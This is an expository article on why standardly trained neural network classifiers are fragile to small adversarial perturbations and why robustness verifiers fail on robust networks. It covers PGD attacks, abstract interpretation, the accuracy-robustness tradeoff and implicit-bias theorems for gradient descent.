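# Why standard training leaves neural networks fragile to small perturbations, and why robustness proofs can fail on robust networks

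## Average loss, worst-case loss and proofs of robustness

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone slightly changes its input to cause an error. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, where the change can be too small for a person to notice. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way have very little robustness. A network can label almost every picture in a test set correctly and still mislabel nearly identical copies of most of them. Some researchers change how networks learn so that they mislabel fewer of these copies. Others try to prove that a given network mislabels no nearly identical copy of a given picture. The proof methods that are fast enough for large networks often fail on pictures where the network is in fact robust.

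### Scores, margins and two kinds of loss

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, such as a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the margin is the score of y minus the highest score among the other classes, so the answer is correct when the margin is positive.

A neural network computes f in layers. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and adds learned constants. A ReLU unit then computes max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with two inputs. For the input (0.2, 0.3), the first affine layer produces 0.5 and −0.1, the ReLU units turn these into 0.5 and 0, and the last layer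 produces the scores 1 and 0. The network picks the first class with a margin of 1. Without the ReLU units, the whole network would be a single affine function, which would be easy to analyse but could not represent much.

Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss L(f(x), y), a penalty that grows as the score of the correct class falls behind the others. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss. With two classes it equals log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin, so a margin of 5 costs about 0.007 and a margin of −10 costs about 10. Standard training minimises the average loss,

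E[ L(f(x), y) ],

where E stands for the mean over examples.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimising a different quantity, of a type that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. It requires a decision about which changes δ to allow. The most common choice, and the default from here on, is to let every coordinate of the input move up or down by at most ε, the perturbation radius. (Mathematicians call the largest change to any single coordinate the ℓ∞ norm of δ.) The worst-case loss is then

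E[ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ within radius ε.

The goal makes sense only if the radius ε is small. Mądry and colleagues point out that if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε exceeds 0.5, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform gray, so no classifier can label them all correctly.

The worst-case loss can never be lower than the average loss, because δ = 0 is one of the allowed changes. It can be far higher, because the average loss depends on f only at the examples themselves. In an invented problem with one input, two classes and a single training example at x = 1, suppose network A has the margin 5x and network B has the margin 5 − 500·|x − 1|, which takes only two ReLU units to compute. At x = 1 both have a margin of 5 and a loss of about 0.007, so their average losses are the same. If x can change by up to 0.03, A's margin drops to 4.85 at worst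 and its loss barely changes, while B's margin can drop to −10, which raises its loss to 10.

With a single input, more data would eventually expose B, because some new example would land close to x = 1. More data helps much less with hundreds or thousands of pixels, because an attacker can choose a combination of pixel changes that ordinary sampling would practically never produce. In this sense, standard training places no direct constraint on the worst-case loss. Any robustness it yields has to come indirectly, from the architecture, the data, or the kind of solution that gradient descent tends to reach.

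### The discovery of adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues discovered the problem and coined the term "adversarial examples". They used an optimisation algorithm to find small changes that made a network misclassify an image. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, networks with a test error below 2% fell to 0% accuracy on the altered digits. Random noise of similar size did almost no harm. This suggests that the networks were vulnerable to changes in particular directions, which random noise rarely hits, rather than to any disturbance. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors lie in pockets of very low probability near virtually every test case.

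The same altered image often fooled other networks, including networks with a different architecture or different training data. Depth is not the cause, since linear classifiers have the same problem. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, adding that many people had read the results as a flaw of deep networks in particular.

### Searching for a misclassified point

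An attack is a search for an allowed change that makes the network wrong. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the input:

1. Start from a random point within radius ε of the original input x.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each input coordinate, and move every coordinate by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
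3. If a coordinate has moved further than ε from its original value, set it back to the nearest allowed value. Then return to step 2.

In symbols, the point after round t + 1 is x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇L) ), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x^t and Π is the correction in step 3. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 rounds with α = 0.01 and ε = 0.3. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε from x. Even this single step cut the accuracy of their network with standard training from 99.2% on unaltered digits to 6.4%.

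A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on that input, because anyone can run the network on the altered image and check. A failed attack is inconclusive because the loss has many local peaks within the allowed region, and PGD may climb one that is not the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is good evidence that a gradient-based search seldom misses a much higher peak that another such search would find, though they acknowledged that the experiment cannot exclude isolated peaks.

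Their results also show that measured robustness depends on how thoroughly the attack searches. They attacked an MNIST network trained on perturbed digits, a method known as adversarial training. The same network kept 95.6% accuracy under the one-step attack, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% under 100 steps with 20 restarts. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that a failed attack does not establish robustness, because robustness is a claim about every point in the region and a heuristic search can miss some of them.

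### Proving that no such point exists

Checking every allowed input is infeasible. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of one image of the digit 8 in which 84 bright pixels may each become brighter. With 64-bit numbers, this allows more than 10^1154 different images.

They got around this with abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for proving properties of computer programs. It replaces exact behaviour with a simpler description that is certain to cover it. Urban (2025) explains this with a shopping bill in the lecture course *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning*. Four items cost $9.95, $35.85, $24.95 and $4.85. Rounding each price up to a multiple of ten gives $10, $40, $30 and $10, or $90. The true total cannot exceed the rounded one, so a shopper with $100 has enough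 money. If the shopper had only $80, the rounded total would raise a false alarm, because the items actually cost $75.60.

A verifier for neural networks can use a family of sets that a computer can describe compactly. The simplest are boxes, which have one lower and one upper bound per coordinate. Zonotopes, which are symmetric shapes with slanted sides, can follow the data more closely, and general polyhedra more closely still, but they require more computation. The verifier starts with a set from the family that contains every allowed input. It passes this set through the network one layer at a time, each time computing a new set that contains everything the layer could produce from the old one. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the last set, the network is robust on all the allowed inputs. With boxes, this procedure is interval bound propagation (IBP), which *Learning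 Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes as requiring the least computation of any verifier of its kind.

The last set is an overapproximation: it contains every output the network can produce and usually others that it cannot. Gehr and colleagues show how the extra points can make a proof fail, using the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2). The claim to prove is that 2x₁ − x₂ is at least −2 at all four, which is true because the values are −1, 1, −1 and 2. The smallest box around the points lets x₁ run from 0 to 2 and x₂ from 1 to 3. It includes the corner (0, 3), which is not one of the four points, and the proof fails because the value there is −3. A zonotope around the same points excludes that corner. The lowest value of 2x₁ − x₂ on the zonotope is exactly −2, so the proof succeeds.

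A verifier, a program that attempts such proofs, is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust. It is complete if it is sound and, given enough time, also proves robustness whenever robustness holds. According to Cousot's overview *Abstract Interpretation* (2008), incompleteness causes false alarms, and no automatic tool can avoid incompleteness for computer programs in general. Complete verifiers do exist for ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-complete, and their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units. Large networks therefore usually get an incomplete verifier, which may return a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

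A sound certification method can still be implemented incorrectly in software. Tobler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, examined a published certifier and found that it approved any output in which all the scores were equal. Such an output has no margin, so the slightest change could change the predicted class. They used gradient descent to find inputs that produced all-zero scores on models for three standard image datasets, and the program certified these inputs as robust at any radius.

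### What a failed proof can mean

Attacks and verifiers both bound the lowest margin that the network reaches within radius ε of an input. The input is robust exactly when this minimum is positive. An attack evaluates the network at particular points, so the lowest margin it finds is an upper bound on the minimum. A sound verifier computes a lower bound. A positive lower bound proves that the input is robust, while a negative margin found by the attack is a counterexample.

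Counting inputs over a test set turns this into an ordering of percentages. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly at every point within radius ε, and for most networks nobody knows it. Accuracy under attack is the share for which a particular attack finds no misclassified point, and certified accuracy is the share for which a particular verifier finds a proof. Every input with a sound proof is robust, and every robust input survives every attack. So:

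certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Papers use the term "robust accuracy" differently. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed for certification, uses it in the sense given here and treats the certified figure as a lower bound. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) uses it for the share that a verifier certifies and has a separate term for the true value.

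Suppose a network classifies 95 out of 100 test inputs correctly. PGD finds a misclassified point near 25 of the 95, and a verifier proves another 40 robust. Suppose also that someone later runs a complete verifier until it has determined whether each of the remaining 30 is robust.

| Number of inputs | Attack | Verifier | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | not needed | not needed | wrong without any change |
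| 25 | finds a misclassified point | no proof | not robust |
| 8 | finds nothing | no proof | not robust |
| 22 | finds nothing | no proof | robust |
| 40 | finds nothing | proof | robust |

Certified accuracy is 40%, robust accuracy is 62% and accuracy under attack is 70%. The first verifier failed on 55 of the correctly classified inputs. For 33 of these, no sound verifier could have succeeded because a counterexample exists, although PGD missed it in 8 cases. For the other 22, the network was robust, but the verifier failed because the set it computed was too large.

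The first verifier's output alone does not separate these two groups. It might report a lower bound of −0.4 on the margin both for an input whose true minimum is 0.3 and for one whose true minimum is −0.1. A stronger attack can show that some undecided inputs are not robust, and a tighter verifier, which takes more computation, can prove that others are. The size of the undecided group depends heavily on the network. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) reports that after ordinary training, verifiers can prove robustness for only a small percentage of the images on which attacks fail.

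## A linear classifier that relies on ten thousand weak features

Standard training does not directly constrain the worst-case loss, but this does not explain why it so often produces a fragile classifier instead of a robust one that fits the data equally well. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proposed that in some problems no equally good robust classifier exists. The paper constructs a problem, simple enough to solve by hand, in which the most accurate classifier is fragile and every robust classifier makes more mistakes.

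### The best classifier when nobody attacks

Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature and d weak ones. The strong feature x₁ equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each weak feature follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, independently of the others. Tsipras and colleagues use p = 0.95 as their example and show that η = 3/√d is large enough for a simple classifier to exceed 99% accuracy. With d = 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03.

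A single weak feature is almost worthless, since its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. To combine all the features in the best possible way, a classifier should add up their log-odds. The log-odds of an observed value is the logarithm of how many times more likely that value is when y = +1 than when y = −1. For the strong feature it is plus or minus ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. For a weak feature with the value x, the formula for the normal distribution gives

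((x + η)² − (x − η)²) / 2 = 2ηx,

so each weak feature gets the weight 2η = 0.06. The optimal score is therefore linear:

s(x) = 2.94 · x₁ + 0.06 · (sum of the 10,000 weak features).

The classifier outputs +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. When y = +1, the weak part of the score has a mean of 0.06 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 18 and a standard deviation of 0.06 × √10,000 = 6. The mean is three standard deviations above zero, so the weak features alone give the right answer 99.87% of the time. Adding the strong feature raises this to 99.95%. The strong feature alone would be right 95% of the time, but it rarely changes the answer in the optimal score because it contributes only 2.94 in either direction, compared with the weak features' mean of 18.

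### Shifting every weak feature by 0.06

Suppose an attacker knows the label and can change each feature by up to ε = 0.06. If y = +1, the attacker subtracts 0.06 from every weak feature, which moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03. This change is too small to notice in a single feature, which varies with a standard deviation of 1. But the score drops by 0.06 × 0.06 × 10,000 = 36, so the mean of the weak part goes from 18 to −18, and the weak features now give the right answer 0.13% of the time.

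The table below shows the accuracy of three fixed classifiers as the shift grows. The attacker does not change the strong feature, since such small shifts in it would have little effect.

| Shift against the label | Mean of the weak part | Weak features only | Optimal score | Strong feature only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 99.87% | 99.95% | 95% |
| 0.015 | 9 | 93.3% | 97.0% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 0 | 50% | 66.9% | 95% |
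| 0.06 | −18 | 0.13% | 0.6% | 95% |

At a shift of 0.03, the weak features have the same distribution for both labels, so they contain no information about y. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) works out the general case for two normally distributed classes. An attacker who can change each coordinate by ε can remove all information about the label from every feature whose mean is smaller than ε. The best robust classifier can use only the remaining features, and in this problem only the strong feature remains.

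Random changes of the same size would do far less damage because most of them would cancel. If each weak feature moved up or down by 0.06 at random, the score would typically move by 0.36 instead of 36. This fits the finding of Szegedy and colleagues that random noise rarely fools a network. This example may also explain why an altered image often fools several networks at once. Any accurate classifier for this problem has to use the weak features, so all such classifiers are vulnerable to the same shift.

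Standard training leads to the fragile solution. Tsipras and colleagues proved this for the soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with the loss max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin, and a penalty on large weights. They assume that η is slightly larger, at least 4/√d, and that p is at most 0.975. Minimising the average loss then gives a clean accuracy above 99% and a robust accuracy below 1% at ε = 2η. Minimising the worst-case loss at the same ε gives a classifier that ignores the weak features and has an accuracy of p, with or without an attack. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the mean margin but lets the attacker subtract ε, so when ε is larger than η, the weight lowers the mean margin under attack.

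### Why no other classifier does better

A nonlinear classifier, such as a deep network, cannot avoid the conflict either. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

if ε is at least 2η. (Here δ is an error rate, not a change to the input.) For p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%.

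The proof uses the attack described above. Shifting the weak features of a +1 example by 2η gives them exactly the distribution they have in −1 examples. The classifier therefore cannot distinguish an attacked example with y = +1 and x₁ = +1 from an unaltered −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. If it classifies the first as +1, it must also classify the second as +1, which is a mistake.

Let A be the error rate on unaltered examples whose strong feature is right, and B the error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier is right on attacked examples exactly as often as it is wrong on the unaltered examples they imitate. Averaged over both labels, this gives

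clean error = p·A + (1 − p)·B,

accuracy under this attack = p·B + (1 − p)·A.

To do well under attack with few clean errors, a classifier should make all its errors on examples whose strong feature is misleading. Only 5% of unaltered examples are like this, but under attack the other 95% look like them. With a clean error of 1%, the classifier can be wrong on 20% of the misleading examples, so its accuracy under attack is 0.95 × 20% = 19%. At a clean error of 5%, the theorem's bound reaches 95%. The strong feature alone achieves this accuracy, so the bound cannot be tightened at that error rate.

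The proof holds for any form of classifier and any amount of training data, so a larger network or dataset would not help.

### The linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had used similar arithmetic four years earlier as a general explanation of adversarial examples. If a score is linear, with weights w₁ to wₙ, then changing each coordinate by at most ε can move the score by at most

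ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The attacker reaches this maximum by moving every coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight. In the example with ten thousand weak features, the absolute weights add up to about 603, so an ε of 0.06 moves the score by about 36. Goodfellow and colleagues stressed that the movement of the score grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, even though the limit on each coordinate stays the same.

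The classifier is fragile because it relies on individually weak features, not simply because it has many inputs. More inputs let an attacker change the score more, but they can also increase the score on ordinary inputs. For a linear score without a constant term, the smallest ε that brings the score to zero is its absolute value divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For the weak part in the example, this is typically 18/600 = 0.03, which equals η. If every weak feature had η = 0.5, an attacker would need to change each one by about 0.5, however many there were. With η = 3/√d, the radius at which the weak part typically fails falls from 0.3 for a hundred features to 0.003 for a million.

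Linear classifiers for real images behave this way. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell the handwritten digits 3 and 7 apart. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered digits and 99% when each pixel could change by 0.25. Tsipras and colleagues trained one on the digits 5 and 7 and attacked it at ε = 0.2. With ordinary training, its accuracy on the training images was 98.4% without an attack and 13.7% under attack. Training on perturbed digits gave 94.1% without an attack and 76.1% under attack. The sum of the absolute weights fell from 41 to 14, which reduced the largest change the attacker could make to the classifier's score from 8.2 to 2.7. (The published test results for the second classifier must contain an error, because they give a higher accuracy under attack than without one.) A classifier with ordinary training that used only the few pixels most correlated with the label was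 even more robust.

It is less clear how far the explanation extends to deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that units such as ReLUs, which engineers chose because they make training easier, leave a network nearly linear around each input. In one experiment that fits this view, a network trained on randomly perturbed digits still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for one trained without the noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

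Direct measurements contradict the literal hypothesis. A ReLU network divides its input space into many regions and is exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its adversarial version crosses many regions, and that FGSM directions tend to cross more than random directions do. But many small effects could still add up much as they do in a linear classifier if the slopes in neighbouring regions are similar.

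Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network with enough units can produce different outputs for different training examples while keeping its output constant around each one, which a linear score cannot do.

### Rare errors that lie close to most inputs

A theorem about the normal distribution shows that even rare errors can be close to most inputs. Unlike the rest of this discussion, it uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

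Suppose every coordinate of the input independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let Φ(a) be the probability that a coordinate is below a. If a set of inputs has probability Φ(a), then the inputs within distance t of that set have probability at least Φ(a + t). This is the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the main tool in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018). If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs, its set of errors has a = −2.33. Choosing t = 2.33 gives Φ(0) = 1/2, so at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error. At least 99% lie within 4.65. These distances are small compared with the typical length of an input with 10,000 coordinates, which is √10,000 = 100.

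The bound is exact when the errors fill everything on one side of a flat boundary, as they do for the classifier that uses only the weak features. For a given error rate, this shape keeps errors as far as possible from the typical input. Among +1 examples, the classifier's error rate is 0.13%, and the median distance to an error is 3, which is a change of 0.03 in each of the 10,000 coordinates. The classifier is fragile even though no other classifier with the same error rate on these examples could have a larger median distance.

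Images do not follow a normal distribution, so Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added normally distributed noise to an image and studied the noisy copies. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per coordinate and a classifier with a flat boundary mislabels 1% of the copies. The nearest error is then 0.23 away from the original image. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with 3,072 numbers each, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

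Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on several networks for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a larger photograph collection. For most test images, PGD found an error at about the distance that a flat boundary would imply, given how often the network failed on noisy images. This does not make nearby adversarial examples inevitable, because they could be much further away for a network that made almost no errors on noisy images.

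The conclusion that every classifier must be fragile depends on assuming that the images of each class are spread widely through the space of possible inputs. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) showed in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. They also showed that a robust classifier does exist if every class occupies such a region and the regions are far enough apart.

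Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, estimated these volumes for photographs of seeds and food and for AI-generated images. They fitted a box around each class and found that the box's volume was tiny and shrank rapidly as resolution increased. With these volumes, an earlier impossibility theorem gave a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, so the bound was uninformative. The estimates are rough because most of the images in each box were altered copies of a few hundred or a few thousand originals. In the same study, attacks needed a smaller mean squared change per pixel as resolution increased, even though the theorem no longer predicted this. It is not known whether the effect comes from the geometry of the data or from the networks.

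### How far apart image classes are

The main objection to applying the model of Tsipras and colleagues to images is that its two classes overlap, while real image classes seem to be far apart. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. Distance here is again the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest distances they found were several times larger than the radii that researchers usually allow:

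| Dataset | Usual ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN figure for training images excludes three duplicate or very noisy examples out of 73,257. Restricted ImageNet also has a few such examples.

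Yang and colleagues then proved that if all classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An image that moves by less than r stays less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, since those were at least 2r away. For CIFAR-10, r can be 0.106, half the separation of 0.212 and more than three times the usual radius. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues no such r exists, because the strong feature is sometimes wrong and the normal distributions of the weak features overlap everywhere.

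The proof requires whole classes to be far apart, including images nobody has collected. The measurements cover only the images in the datasets, so, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, they do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the full distribution. This gap matters a great deal in high dimensions. In the ten-thousand-feature model, two examples with opposite labels differ by more than 4 in about 47 weak features on average, and the chance that no weak feature differs by that much is around 10⁻²⁰. If we drew 60,000 examples, even the closest pair with opposite labels would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in some feature, which is over 60 times the radius of 0.06. The same measurement would show these classes as very well separated, although the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

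The case for images therefore rests partly on the assumption that truly ambiguous images are rare. This seems plausible for clear photographs, and Pal and colleagues point out that people are quite robust when they classify natural images. But Tsipras and colleagues write that people are less accurate than machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. If so, the highest accuracy on these benchmarks might depend partly on brittle features, even though a robust classifier could come close to it.

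*On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) allows classifiers of any shape and compares the boundary that minimises the worst-case error with the boundary of the most accurate classifier. If the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth, and some further conditions hold, the two boundaries are at most Cε apart. But C grows in proportion to the number of dimensions d, so this guarantee is strong only if ε is small compared with 1/d. The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies when ε is at least 6/√d, which is 600 times 1/d when d is 10,000.

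If the objection is right about images, accuracy and robustness need not conflict there, but the explanation of how standard training can produce fragile classifiers still holds. Using a weak feature that helps with the training examples lowers the average loss, whether or not a robust and equally accurate alternative exists. Tsipras and colleagues made this point themselves, and later experiments tested whether networks use such features in real images.

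Training methods have also not produced the perfect classifier that the distances seem to permit. On SVHN, Yang and colleagues reached 96.7% clean accuracy and 1.5% accuracy under attack with ordinary training. Their most robust networks were trained with TRADES, which penalises a network for changing its output within the radius. One of these had 94.1% clean accuracy and 62.4% under attack. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to poor generalisation, because the robust networks did far better on training images than on test images. Dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the difference.

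In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) separated the two explanations by building realistic image datasets for which they could compute the most accurate possible classifier. That classifier was fragile on some datasets and provably robust on others. Where it was robust, convolutional networks, the usual type for images, still consistently learned a fragile classifier from the same data, while support vector machines that compare images by distance learned a robust one. On those datasets, a conflict between accuracy and robustness cannot be the cause of the fragility, which leaves the networks' architecture or the solutions that gradient descent tends to find.

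## Clustered data: a robust network exists and gradient descent misses it

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit those examples in infinitely many ways. Gradient descent, which lowers the loss by repeatedly making small changes to the weights, reaches only some of these solutions, even when all of them have almost the same loss. Researchers call this the implicit bias of gradient descent. They have mostly studied it to explain why trained networks do well on new examples, but since 2022 several theorems have shown that it can also produce a fragile network on data for which a robust one exists.

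### Small weights and large distances

The theorems concern networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units, which compute

f(x) = v₁ · max(0, w₁·x + b₁) + … + v_m · max(0, w_m·x + b_m).

The two classes are labelled +1 and −1, and the network predicts the sign of f(x). Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number changes the size of f(x) but not its sign, so the predictions depend only on the ratios between the weights. Distances in this section are Euclidean.

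Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, and they grow without limit. Lyu and Li, and also Ji and Telgarsky, worked out what happens to the proportions. Their theorem describes gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the average loss on n examples ever falls below 1/n, the proportions converge to those of a network that satisfies the first-order conditions for this problem:

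minimise the sum of all squared weights, subject to y · f(x) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Mathematicians call these the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Networks that don't have the smallest weights can also satisfy them, but roughly speaking, gradient flow tends toward small weights that fit the data.

For a linear classifier, the smallest weights also give the largest distance between the decision boundary and the nearest training example, because this distance is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that keeping the weights small can conflict with keeping this distance large when a network has a hidden layer. They assumed n training points of length √d in d dimensions, nearly at right angles to one another. If the angles are close enough to right angles,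 there is a network whose answer stays the same when any training point is shifted by up to about √d/4. But in every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, a shift of order √(d/n) changes the answer at every training point, provided that each class has a fixed share of the points.

This theorem covers only the training points, and it requires fewer training points than input coordinates. In experiments with a much larger dataset, Vardi and colleagues found that the same shift also changed the answer on almost all examples.

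### The theorem for clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both restrictions by replacing the single points with clusters. Each example comes from one of k clusters, all equally likely. Cluster j has a label and a centre μⱼ of length √d. An example is the centre plus normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each coordinate. The training data include the label of each example but not its cluster. The centres must be nearly orthogonal, which means nearly at right angles, and there cannot be too many of them:

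k · (q + 4σ√d · ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d · ln d + 1) / 10,

where q is the largest absolute inner product between two centres.

This condition is strict. With d = 10,000 and k = 100 exactly orthogonal centres, σ must be below about 0.0024, so each cluster has a radius of at most about 0.24, while the centres are 141 apart.

If the training set has at least k · (ln d)² examples, or about 8,500 in this case, then with high probability every network that satisfies the KKT conditions classifies almost all new examples correctly. This holds for any number of hidden units, so a very large network does not overfit here. (There is also an upper limit on the size of the training set, but it grows faster than any power of d.)

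Frei and colleagues then proved that a robust network exists. It has one hidden unit per cluster, classifies almost all new examples correctly, and for large d gives the same output under any shift of length up to √d/8. No classifier could withstand shifts longer than some multiple of √d, since the clusters are only about that far apart.

Gradient flow does not reach this network if there are many clusters. For every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, a single vector z changes the answer on almost all new examples. The attacker subtracts z from positive examples and adds it to negative ones. The vector is a multiple of the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative centres, and its length is at most of order

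√(d / (c²k)),

where c is the smaller class's share of the clusters. If c stays fixed, the trained network is therefore less robust than the best possible one by a factor that grows like √k. Since z depends only on the centres, the same shift works against every network that gradient flow can converge to.

The theorem gives orders of magnitude, and its constants are large. With balanced classes and tiny clusters, the proof gives z a length of about 18 · √(d/k). For d = 10,000 and k = 100 this is 180, which is more than the distance between two centres, so the bound is not useful at this size. It falls below half the distance between centres only with more than about 650 clusters. A direct calculation for a particular network gives a much smaller shift.

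### Adding up the centres

One example has 100 exactly orthogonal centres in d = 10,000 dimensions, 50 positive and 50 negative. Each centre has length 100, and half the distance between two centres is √(d/2), or about 71. No classifier can label every centre correctly and keep those labels under all perturbations up to a size larger than this.

The simplest accurate network has two hidden units. The weight vector w₊ of the positive unit is the sum of the positive centres divided by d, and w₋ is the same for the negative centres:

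f(x) = max(0, w₊·x) − max(0, w₋·x).

Each centre has an inner product of d with itself and zero with any other centre. So at a positive centre, the positive unit outputs 1 and the negative unit outputs 0. The network classifies all 100 centres correctly.

The vector w₊ has a length of √50 · 100 / 10,000, or about 0.071. A shift of length t directly against it lowers the unit's output by 0.071t, so the output reaches zero at

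t = √(2d/k) ≈ 14.

An attacker can do better by raising the negative unit at the same time. A shift of length 10 in the direction of z lowers the positive unit from 1 to 0.5 and raises the negative unit from 0 to 0.5. The score is then zero, and any longer shift in this direction changes the answer. In general, the score reaches zero at length √(d/k). The shift of length 10 changes each of the 10,000 coordinates by about 0.1 on average, while a typical coordinate has size 1.

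This shift hardly brings the input closer to any one negative centre, because it moves the input by only 1 along the direction of each centre, and the centres have length 100. But the negative unit adds up 50 of these movements, and the positive unit loses another 50. The effects accumulate as they do in the linear classifier with ten thousand weak features, although here one direction would be enough to classify each example.

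The robust network of Frei and colleagues avoids this with one unit per cluster. Unit j has the weight vector 4μⱼ/d and the bias −2, and its output is added to the score if the cluster's label is positive and subtracted if it is negative. At the centre of the unit's own cluster, the input to its ReLU is 4 − 2 = 2. At every other centre the input is −2, so the unit outputs zero. The shift of length 10 changes each of these inputs by 0.04. The correct unit still outputs 1.96, and the others still output zero because the bias keeps their inputs negative. Starting from a centre, a shift must have length at least 50 to bring the score to zero and at least 71 to give it the wrong sign.

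The size of the weights may explain why gradient descent misses the robust network. Suppose we rescale each network to have the smallest weights that satisfy y · f(x) ≥ 1 at every centre without changing its answers. The squared weights then add up to about 0.28 for the network with two units and about 200 for the robust one. Most of the difference comes from the negative biases.

How much robustness is lost by adding up the centres depends heavily on the number of clusters. With only two clusters, one for each class, √(d/k) equals half the distance between the centres, and adding them up doesn't reduce robustness.

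### Feature averaging and finer labels

The theorem of Frei and colleagues describes the limit of infinitely long training but does not identify the network that training produces. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that training produces the network that adds up the centres. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved this in a similar setting for ordinary gradient descent with a finite number of steps.

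Li and colleagues assumed exactly orthogonal centres, noise with a standard deviation of 1, very small starting weights and fixed output weights. After enough steps, the weight vector of every positive hidden unit is close to a multiple of the sum of the positive centres, and the same holds for the negative units and centres. They call this feature averaging (the features are the cluster centres). The network then has almost 100% clean accuracy but almost zero robust accuracy at a radius of order √(d/k).

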